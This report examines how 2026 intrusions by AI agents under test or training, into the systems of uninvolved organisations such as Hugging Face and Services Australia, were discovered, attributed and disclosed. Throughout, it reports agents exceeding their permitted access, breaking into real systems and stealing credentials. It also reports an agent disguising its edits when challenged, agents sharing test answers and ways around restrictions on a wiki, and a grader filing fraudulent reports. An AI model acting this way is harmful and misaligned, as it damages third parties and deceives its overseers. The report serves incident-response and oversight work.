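# Detecting and disclosing harms that AI agents cause to uninvolved third parties

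## Who is involved and which delays matter

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent in an internal OpenAI training and evaluation programme broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. The agency learned of the break-in twelve weeks later, from an email. In several other cases that year, an agent under test or in training entered the systems of an organisation that had no part in the work. Some of those organisations noticed within days, while others learned of it only when the AI company wrote to them.

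An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Nobody has to approve the steps in between. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four intrusions in its own tests. According to its alignment assessment of these intrusions, the runs behind them each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A run's transcript records what the agent read, wrote and did, and usually includes the reasoning the model wrote between commands.

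Developers run agents in this way both to train them and to evaluate them. In a training run, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. In an evaluation run, the developer measures what the model can do but doesn't adjust it. Cybersecurity evaluations often take the form of "capture the flag", in which the tester hides a piece of secret information on another machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion through a retrospective review, which searched stored transcripts for intrusions that nobody noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Staff could not have read that many transcripts as they came in.

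### How a test reaches a stranger's system

Models on general release come with classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. Developers commonly run cybersecurity evaluations without these filters because they want to measure the most a model could do, which blocked attempts would hide. The models in Anthropic's tests kept their safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But with the filters off, the safety of people outside the evaluation depends largely on keeping the agent contained.

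An agent can attack a system without being told to attack anything. The Medicare agent had a research task. In May 2026, another OpenAI agent, in a training run, had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files. It could not open the files, so it tried to break into an internal service to reach them. OpenAI described the incident in its technical report on a later and much larger intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

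Agents are usually contained in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer on which their commands run. Many tasks need software packages from outside, so a sandbox often has a narrow opening through which an internal service fetches them for the agent. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* compared cases that came to light in July and August 2026 and traced them to different failures. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service and reached Hugging Face from there. Misconfigurations left an internet connection open in tests of Anthropic and Meta models, and Anthropic's prompts had told the model that it had no such connection. In a test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the list of permitted addresses was too broad, and the model fetched the answers to its test from the code-hosting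 site GitHub, which is cheating but not an intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools.

These differences affect the chance of detection. A developer that believes a run is sealed off has little reason to monitor outgoing traffic, and neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew of the open connection until Anthropic searched its transcripts in late July. When access is deliberate, harmful connections are mixed in with legitimate ones. AISI's security team caught its case only when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that nobody had built real-time monitoring for the evaluation.

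### The parties and the evidence each holds

Here, "developer" means the company or institute whose model or test run caused the harm. The organisation that made the model and the one that ran the test can be different. In AISI's case, AISI ran the tests on models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluation contractor is an outside firm that builds or runs a developer's tests. Irregular, a contractor based in Tel Aviv, operated the test environments in Anthropic's case, in Meta's and in a separate case involving OpenAI models. Its spokesperson traced the Meta incident to the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed. One contractor's mistake can therefore lead to intrusions by several developers' models.

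The affected organisation is one that had no part in the test but whose systems or data the agent reached without permission. An organisation can be affected without being targeted. One of Anthropic's agents published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent obtained the company's credentials and used them to gain further access. The people whose data an affected organisation holds have no dealings with the developer and will normally hear of an intrusion, if at all, from the organisation.

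Hosting providers can pass on a notice to affected customers whom the developer cannot identify. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that its agents used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion, one as a relay and another to store data. In one instance, an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, but did not compromise Modal's own platform. The customer was the affected organisation, but Modal was the party that knew who the customer was. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what AISI's agents had left behind and to notify the users they had interacted with.

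The authorities are the police, cybersecurity agencies, privacy regulators and, if the affected organisation is a public body, the government responsible for it. The law determines which of them must be told of an intrusion and how soon. An organisation may report an intrusion before its source is known, as Hugging Face did when it notified law enforcement.

No single party holds the whole record. The affected organisation has its server logs, and it alone can tell which of its files are sensitive and whom they concern. For example, Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events and recognised the work of an autonomous agent system, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the model used as "still not known". The developer has the transcript, which shows the agent's identity, its task and the commands it gave. The developer or contractor that operates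 the test environment may also have an egress log, which records connections from that environment to outside addresses. Hosting providers have the activity records of the accounts an agent used.

In the Hugging Face case, the connection emerged when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their records, neither of which would have been conclusive alone. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

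Still, the parties are not on equal terms. An organisation that has noticed nothing does not know there is anything to ask for. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, observed that in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and looked at it only after something unrelated prompted a search. The firm adds that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves, which is true of the two that Anthropic had reached but not of Hugging Face.

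A transcript is better evidence of what an agent did than of why. In July, Anthropic relied on the reasoning in transcripts when it wrote that its models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It weakened that claim after further experiments, which found that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The commands in a transcript are less open to dispute, but the transcript can still miss part of the damage, for instance when a program that the agent left running on a stranger's server copies data somewhere else.

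### Five moments and the delays between them

Any account of such a case is organised around five moments. The intrusion is the access, whether or not anyone intended it. Discovery is when a party realises that an intrusion has occurred, and it is counted separately for the affected organisation and the developer. Attribution is when someone establishes which agent, and so which developer, was responsible. Notification is when someone tells the affected organisation, an affected person or an authority. Public disclosure is when someone publishes the fact that the intrusion occurred.

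Who discovers an intrusion first varies. The table compares the Hugging Face intrusion, which the affected organisation discovered first, with the Services Australia intrusion, which the developer discovered first. The Australian dates come mainly from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| Affected organisation discovers it | by 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
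| Developer discovers it | 20 July | by 12 August |
| Attribution | 20 July | by 12 August |
| Developer notifies the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | by 28 September |
| **Dwell time** | at most 5 days | 84 days |
| **Developer's delay in discovery** | 9 days | at most 54 days |
| **Developer's delay in notifying** | less than a day | at least 29 days |

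Dwell time runs from the start of the intrusion until the affected organisation discovers it, however it learns of it. The developer's delay in discovery starts at the same point but ends when the developer finds out. Its delay in notifying runs from then until it sends a notice to the affected organisation. Hugging Face found out before OpenAI did, so OpenAI's delays did not affect the dwell time there. At Services Australia, the dwell time was the sum of OpenAI's delay in discovery, its delay in notifying and the day or so that its email sat unread in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Searching transcripts sooner would have shortened the 54 days, but not the month in which OpenAI had a record of the intrusion and the agency did not.

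The two columns also differ in how easily an intrusion can be attributed. A developer that finds an intrusion in its own transcripts knows at once whose agent it was, while an affected organisation that finds one in its server logs may not, even if it knows everything else about the incident. OpenAI's staff learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from the public announcement of 16 July. They contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, and found evidence three days later that OpenAI's own agents were involved.

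Each of these dates involves a judgement. OpenAI's agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, in what the company regards as unrelated activity. Counting that as the start would make the dwell time much longer. The date of discovery is also hard to fix for a large company. An OpenAI team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the people in charge of incident response did not learn how significant this was. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal only on 15 September, four days after its staff first read the email.

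Public disclosure can come at almost any point in the sequence. Anthropic published its account on 30 July while it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations concerned. In another case, agents attacked a wiki, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026).

### Two neighbouring problems

In these cases, no person chose the target, unlike in criminal hacking with AI, where a person picks a victim and uses a model to attack it. The agent was pursuing a task that its developer had set for other reasons. The affected organisation cannot see this difference at first. Hugging Face considered that the attacker might be using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available model without safeguards, and it sensibly responded as it would have to any attacker. The difference becomes clear later, when the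 organisation learns that the agent was run by a company it can contact, which has stored transcripts and staff who can answer questions.

Harm to a developer's own customers is a separate matter because a customer has a contract, an account and someone to call. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data, but Hugging Face could learn nothing about its own position from that report. Services Australia had no such customer relationship, which helps explain why news of a government breach arrived through a public tip-off address.

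### The kinds of harm

The simplest harm is an agent reading data it had no right to see. At Services Australia, the data consisted of parts of program files and settings, and a list of files. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. At Hugging Face, agents downloaded four private code repositories, and some copied rows from private datasets into public ones, where other people could read them.

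Agents may also change or delete data, and a first account of an incident can leave this out. In July, Anthropic described the most serious of its cases as involving access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The company added in a later assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Stolen credentials are a separate harm because they keep working after the agent has stopped. Those taken from Hugging Face gave access to cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's internal messaging platform, and all of them had to be replaced. Disruption of service is less well documented. The clearest outage in these cases, in early July, affected OpenAI's own package service. Hugging Face apologised to its users for "any disruption" but did not describe any.

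Clean-up takes time and money even when an agent took nothing of value. Hugging Face rebuilt compromised machines, replaced secrets as a precaution and hired outside forensic specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check a weakness they had learned of by email. AISI's case is borderline. Its agents invented identities to press a volunteer software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. The attempt was not an intrusion, because it gained no access to anyone's system, but it took up the time of a person who had never agreed to be part of a test.

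## How the cases of 2026 were discovered

A single alarm at Hugging Face in mid-July led to the discovery of most of the intrusions that developers announced that summer. Hugging Face published a notice of the attack. Four days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this on 21 July. In response, Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found three intrusions. It told its evaluation contractor, Irregular, which then told OpenAI about another. Two cases were discovered separately. A security alert revealed one at AISI, and outside researchers found the other while looking for traces of agents on the open web.

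### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security signals from its systems, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. Its notice of Thursday 16 July said this happened "earlier this week", so probably no earlier than Monday the 13th. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had first obtained credentials from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July and ran their own commands there that afternoon. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no one responded to some of that weekend's signals until Monday.

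Accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out about the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed a Reuters report that the company knew nothing until Hugging Face published its notice. But in its first announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally".

The dates in the technical report reconcile the two. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts inside OpenAI's research infrastructure. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems at the time, but this activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and had contributed nothing to it. Responders linked the alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and began stopping its runs five and a half hours later. They saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when the two companies compared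 credentials. So OpenAI's monitoring did catch its agents misbehaving, but it caught them attacking OpenAI. By then, eight days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had found them on its own.

Two earlier alerts might have stopped the agents before they reached anyone else, had people drawn the right conclusions from them. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents scanning the internal research network. Responders traced this to an evaluation in which agents were passing messages to one another through the internal package service, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, an alert about an outage led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the same service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and let cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents were on the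 public internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

This part of the account relies on OpenAI's own statements. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reviewing the agents' behaviour. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and Redwood Research lists OpenAI's own investigation as outside the review's scope. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fall outside those dates. Hugging Face can check the dates of the intrusion and the exchange of 20 July against its own records, but it cannot see OpenAI's internal alerts.

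Before the agents reached Hugging Face, they broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. An agent first ran code there on the morning of 9 July. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the case on his blog, quoted Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the customer had "published an unauthenticated endpoint". The agents used the application to relay traffic and later connected it to Hugging Face's private network, so some of the attack would have appeared to Hugging Face to come from this customer. OpenAI's table of key events gives the time of the break-in to the minute but has no entry for anyone telling the customer.

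Hugging Face's own technical timeline also begins on 9 July. The timeline, which skybrian quoted on the discussion site Tildes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions up to the afternoon of 13 July. Roughly two and a half days of the attack took place inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to the timeline, which is consistent with a break-in on 11 July.

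### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. That same day, it found transcripts that suggested internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By Friday it had identified three intrusions (it later counted four). Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on Thursday 30 July.

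In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached the production database described above. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package that compromised a security company. When an internal research model could not reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's internet-facing application.

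The evidence was already in the transcripts. In all four Opus runs, the model's written reasoning at some point identifies the system under attack as real, yet the run continued. The research model reached the same conclusion late in its run and stopped. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular acted on any of these passages at the time. The earliest of the three intrusions happened in April, between 88 and 117 days before Anthropic sent its notices. Anthropic gives no dates for the others. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places all three between April and July, but that entry is a machine-written summary and adds little.

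The public registry to which Mythos 5 uploaded its package had reacted much sooner, automatically removing the package after about an hour. The removal limited the damage but did not lead anyone to the source. The registry's staff learned where the package had come from only when Anthropic told them.

Anthropic presented the discovery as the result of a proactive review, in contrast to OpenAI's case. The review was proactive in that no victim had complained, but Anthropic says it began the review because of OpenAI's disclosure. Once someone looked, finding the intrusions took about a day. Anthropic also says that real-time monitoring or a more thorough reading of transcripts and network logs could have exposed the problem earlier.

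### One contractor, several developers

The matching company name came from Irregular, whose scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check invented names against existing companies and websites, but missed this one because the real domain was little known. The instructions gave the model the target's name and internal addresses. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it went to the real site. In one of these, it then went to another site with a similar name and collected credentials that had been posted there publicly.

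Anthropic's notice to Irregular on 27 July led to the discovery of another case. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional name. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, along with its part in the AISI case. The model had exploited a basic weakness and then operated the site with credentials it found. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

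Meta followed on 5 August with a spokesperson's statement that confirmed the intrusion and blamed Irregular, quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*. Mann identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published by the news site The Information. A single unnamed source told Mann that the model had changed the affected company's internal systems, which is more serious than reading data. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in the US Senate, questioned whether Meta had adequate real-time anomaly detection. The letter gives no intrusion date from Meta's disclosure, and without one nobody outside Meta can work out how long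 the affected organisation was unaware of the intrusion.

Irregular argues that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's and are "not materially separate incidents". This is a fair description of the cause. The number of developers with a case may also exceed the number of organisations harmed, since Irregular describes different developers' models attacking the same domain. But each intrusion is separate for the organisation attacked, because different models may have taken different data. Each developer holds only its own transcripts, so a company that hears from one developer has reason to ask Irregular whether other developers' models also broke into its systems.

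Irregular says it noticed nothing for two reasons. The behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. The logs of a hacking test are also full of permitted attacks, which ordinary security software flags along with any others. Both make it hard to tell from an agent's commands whether something has gone wrong. They matter less for network records, because if an environment is supposed to have no outside connections, any such connection is suspicious.

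The order in which these cases were published is a poor guide to the order in which they were discovered. Irregular held back its own account until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, which it says it did out of respect for their processes.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The agents in AISI's test began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July. AISI noticed three days later, on the morning of 28 July, when it received an alert about traffic through Tor, the anonymity network. The evaluation team was reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

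Some of this speed was due to luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the same actions over an ordinary connection would have been much less noticeable.

After the alert exposed one run, AISI searched all 122 runs of the evaluation with automated scanning and manual reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In one, according to OpenAI, the model reused an access token that another agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside providers. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work. AISI told OpenAI about this on 3 August, six days after the alert. It notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August.

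People outside AISI had probably noticed before AISI did. When somebody publicly challenged the code that the agent was trying to add to an open-source project, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The agent must still have been running then, so the challenge came before AISI shut the runs down and most likely before the alert. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, had also opened it in an isolated environment. These people could see that something was wrong with the contribution, but had no way of seeing that it came from a government institute's test.

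### The German wiki

The wiki case began in May and became public in September. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language site for programmers, as a message board to exchange test answers and ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The technology site tbreak, drawing on the researchers' report, dates the first attempted edit to 11 May and the first successful one to 24 May. The agents went on to make more than 15,000 edits.

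Anyone may edit the wiki, so most of this was misuse of the site, not intrusion. The researchers also found efforts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered these a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Reuters).

The site's moderator was the first to react and began deleting pages in June. The agents responded by creating backup pages. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which was a clue to the source, although anyone can choose such a name.

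Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. They attributed them to OpenAI based on the usernames, the speed and subject matter of the edits, and server logs that pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. This evidence is weaker than a transcript, but OpenAI confirmed the attribution when it acknowledged the episode on 5 September, the day after the researchers and Reuters published, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

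It is still unclear when OpenAI found out. Two people told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the agents' edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI gave no date in its statement. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so the Commission may have known before the public did.

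OpenAI said it had handled the two cases under different procedures. According to its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research question to write up in publications. It had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, so it contacted the victim at once and announced the matter the next day. If that is right, whether outsiders heard of an incident depended largely on how staff first classified it. This probably doesn't fully explain the silence, since Reuters' sources said executives were preoccupied with the other breach.

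More sites soon turned up. Reuters reported at least ten, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher had set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers and an old hobbyist site about text-editing software. None of these owners answered Reuters' messages. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the newly found sites pointed to agent activity before and after the period covered by the original report. Volunteers were still finding sites the following week, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

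### OpenAI's list of 19 cases

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a web page for cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October. The earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

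The four cases OpenAI added that week all dated from June, but it did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent got past the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Questions about whether this was ethical appear several times in its written reasoning. An automated grader, another AI model whose job was to score the research, did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem and marked some of the answers correct. Its review did not bring the intrusion to anyone's attention. In another case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet in public view and spent money from it to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later.

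The total of 19 counts the misalignment cases that OpenAI chose to list, not the organisations affected. Not all of the cases were intrusions, and not all involved an outside victim. In the case of 6 October, for example, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

### How the routes compare

The quickest discoveries came from alarms that went off while an agent was still active or soon afterwards. AISI's discovery came three days after the first unsanctioned action, and Hugging Face's came at most five days after the break-in. Anthropic's search came about three months after the earliest intrusion, and the researchers found the wiki about three months after the first successful edit.

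Whether an affected organisation notices an intrusion depends on its defences. Hugging Face is unusual among victims in having security staff, automated detection and the means to run its own AI models to analyse an intrusion. The company behind the domain in Irregular's scenario lacked several common protections, which Irregular gives as the reason most frontier models could exploit it easily. An organisation like that is easier to break into and less likely to notice, so relying on victims to report intrusions will miss many of the easiest ones.

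Live monitoring by whoever runs the test can be just as fast, but neither of the successful alerts came from a system built to protect outsiders. AISI's tool monitored for unusual data transfers, and OpenAI's for misuse of the company's own accounts. An alert also achieves little if the person on call decides that the activity is normal for a hacking test, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

A retrospective review can find intrusions that raised no alarm, with attribution already settled, and it is slow only because it starts late. Anthropic could have run its search in May but had no reason to until a competitor's public disclosure gave it one. Such a disclosure is therefore also useful to the victims of other developers' agents, who might otherwise have waited much longer.

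Outside researchers and journalists can find only what agents leave in public view. They could read a wiki's edit history but could not have seen the break-ins at the three victims in the Anthropic case. Outside investigation is also the only route that works without the developer's cooperation, and in the wiki case its findings forced a disclosure that OpenAI had not made.

### What remains unpublished

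A case becomes public only if someone notices it, connects it to a developer and decides to publish it. Cases can be lost at each step, and nobody can tell from the published ones how many were. The moderator who deleted agents' pages in June and the registry that removed a malicious package both noticed a problem, but neither announced an AI incident. The owners of the obscure sites that Reuters contacted may still not know that their sites were affected.

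The number of cases a developer has published also depends on how hard it has looked. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs but not its training runs, while some of OpenAI's cases come from training. OpenAI's long list is therefore weak evidence that its agents behave worse than others'. A rival that has published no cases may not have searched for any, so its lack of reports is no evidence that its agents behave better.

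OpenAI's cases are concentrated in May and June, for which there are at least two possible explanations. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, which should have reduced the number of new cases. But if cases usually take months to discover, many from August and September would still have been unknown in mid-October. Either explanation would account for the small number of recent cases on the list, so the list alone is not enough to tell them apart.

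The discoveries also depended on one another. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI might still have found its agents' activity through the alert of 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems, and would then have come across the stolen Hugging Face credentials. But there would have been no public notice to explain the significance of those credentials, and Anthropic's review might have started later or not at all. A few chance events determined much of what is known about 2026, so the published cases are a minimum and cannot be used to estimate the total.

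### The dates

A dash in the table means the date is missing. AISI's own discovery is listed in the developer column because AISI ran the test. The first column gives the first successful edit for the wiki case and the first unsanctioned action for the AISI case, because neither was clearly an intrusion.

| Case | Start | Affected organisation discovers it | Developer discovers it | Attribution | Notification | Public disclosure |
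|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | by 16 July | 20 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: Modal customer | 9 July | – | – | – | – | by 28 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April (earliest) | 27 to 30 July (two of three) | 24 July | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI model tested by Irregular | – | – | 29 July | by 29 July | by 4 August | 4 August |
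| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | – | – | – | – | – | 5 August |
| AISI: GitHub users and others | 25 July | by 28 July (maintainer) | 28 July | 28 July | by 4 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 24 May | June (moderator) | – | late August (outside researchers) | – | 4 September (researchers), 5 September (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | – | September | September | – | by 16 October |
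| OpenAI: Services Australia | 19 June | 11 September | by 12 August | by 12 August | 10 September | by 28 September |

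## Estimating how long an intrusion goes unnoticed

The published dates give a dwell time for only three intrusions: at most 5 days at Hugging Face, 84 days at Services Australia, and at least 88 days for the earliest of Anthropic's three. Security firms have measured dwell times for human intruders for more than a decade, and anyone deciding how far back to search for an agent's intrusion will probably start from their figures. But those figures mostly cover intrusions by people who wanted money or secrets, so they may not hold for agents.

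### Mandiant's figures

The most detailed recent figures are in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours that the firm spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. Mandiant defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised system before detection, counted from the first evidence of malicious activity. If an organisation has already deleted its oldest logs, the intrusion will seem to have begun later than it did, and the measured dwell time will be too short.

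The median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It depended heavily on who made the discovery.

| How the organisation found out | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or security tools | 52% | 9 days | 10 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days | 11 days |
| The attacker, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 7 days | 5 days |
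| **All cases** | 100% | 14 days | 11 days |

One of the report's charts gives 26 days for outside bodies, but its text and its main table both give 25.

Dwell times have fallen a great deal over the long run. The median was 416 days in 2011, when outsiders made 94% of the discoveries, and reached a low of 10 days in 2023. In 2025, 41.5% of organisations found the intruder within a week, but 38.3% still took more than 30 days and 11.6% took more than six months.

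Spies and North Korean IT workers stayed hidden for much longer than other intruders, with a median of 122 days for each group. The IT workers get hired under false or stolen identities and earn money for their government. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to these two groups. Both try to avoid notice, for example by using tools already on the victim's systems and by removing traces of what they did.

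### What IBM, Verizon and the Australian regulator count

IBM's annual study of breach costs gives a figure 13 times as high as Mandiant's. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, a total of 247. Only the 183 days are comparable with dwell time. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the total rose for the first time in five years and was longest, at 256 days, when the data was stored in several places.

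IBM's and Mandiant's figures differ partly because IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, while Mandiant reports a median, which they hardly affect. Even if every case in Mandiant's distribution lasted only the minimum for its band (0 days for those found within a week, 8 days for those in the next band, and so on), the mean would be about 45 days, three times the median.

The two samples also differ. IBM's figures come from a survey of 602 organisations that had a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Mandiant investigates intrusions whether or not the intruder took anything, and it found evidence of data theft in only 40% of them.

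Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has by far the largest sample. It covers more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, in 145 countries, according to a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The summary emphasises that attackers can now compromise a system within hours, rather than the months they once needed. Dwell time starts only after the system is compromised, so this figure doesn't indicate how long an intrusion goes unnoticed.

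In Australia, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must report a breach to the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), if it is likely to seriously harm the people affected. OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026) counted 1,205 such reports in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, and OAIC (2026) announced in October that the number was still rising. These counts don't measure how long each breach went unnoticed.

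Boag reports on the website of the regulator, the OAIC, that Australian government bodies took more than 30 days to identify 74% of the breaches they reported in the second half of 2024, the highest share of any sector. That is about twice the share in Mandiant's cases. A median of 14 days is therefore a poor guide to how long an intrusion would go unnoticed at a body like Services Australia, even if the intruder is human.

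In a more recent Australian analysis of almost 4,800 notifications from 2022 to mid-2026, the security firm Adaca found that government bodies took an average of 108 days to notify the regulator, against three days in 11 other industries. In Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026), Adaca's founder describes government as a sector that "typically only discovers a breach after 100 days". This treats the time taken to report a breach as the time taken to discover it, but an agency could discover a breach in a day and report it four months later, or the reverse.

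Some Australian cases lasted far longer than any of these averages. One mining or manufacturing company took 520 days to identify a breach and almost three months more to report it, according to Resources Review's *Mining sector sees delays in discovery, reporting of data breaches*.

### A dwell time of more than two years

The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) uses an application called REDCap to collect research data. In February 2026 it learned that REDCap had a weakness that could let outsiders in, so it took the application offline at once and called in consultants. UNMC's *Notice of REDCap data security incident* (2026) states that on 18 February the investigation established unauthorised access between 20 September 2023 and 3 February 2026. Those two dates are 867 days apart, although a figure of 858 days has circulated. The dwell time is 882 days if counted up to 18 February,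 when UNMC knew that an intrusion had occurred.

UNMC made this discovery because news of a weakness in the software prompted it to look, much as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic. No alarm had alerted it. By then it was too late for investigators to establish what had happened, including whether anyone had read personal information, so UNMC is notifying everyone whose information it identifies in REDCap and offering credit monitoring to people whose Social Security numbers were there. UNMC has since installed a version of REDCap with better logging, which suggests that the old records lacked detail.

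The intruder has not been publicly identified. In June, Google's threat researchers disclosed a Chinese-linked espionage campaign against REDCap that had lasted nearly two years, according to *Important Security Update*, a notice to staff at Columbia University's medical centre (CUIMC). UNMC's notice does not identify an attacker, and the access there lasted several months longer than that campaign, so the two may be unrelated.

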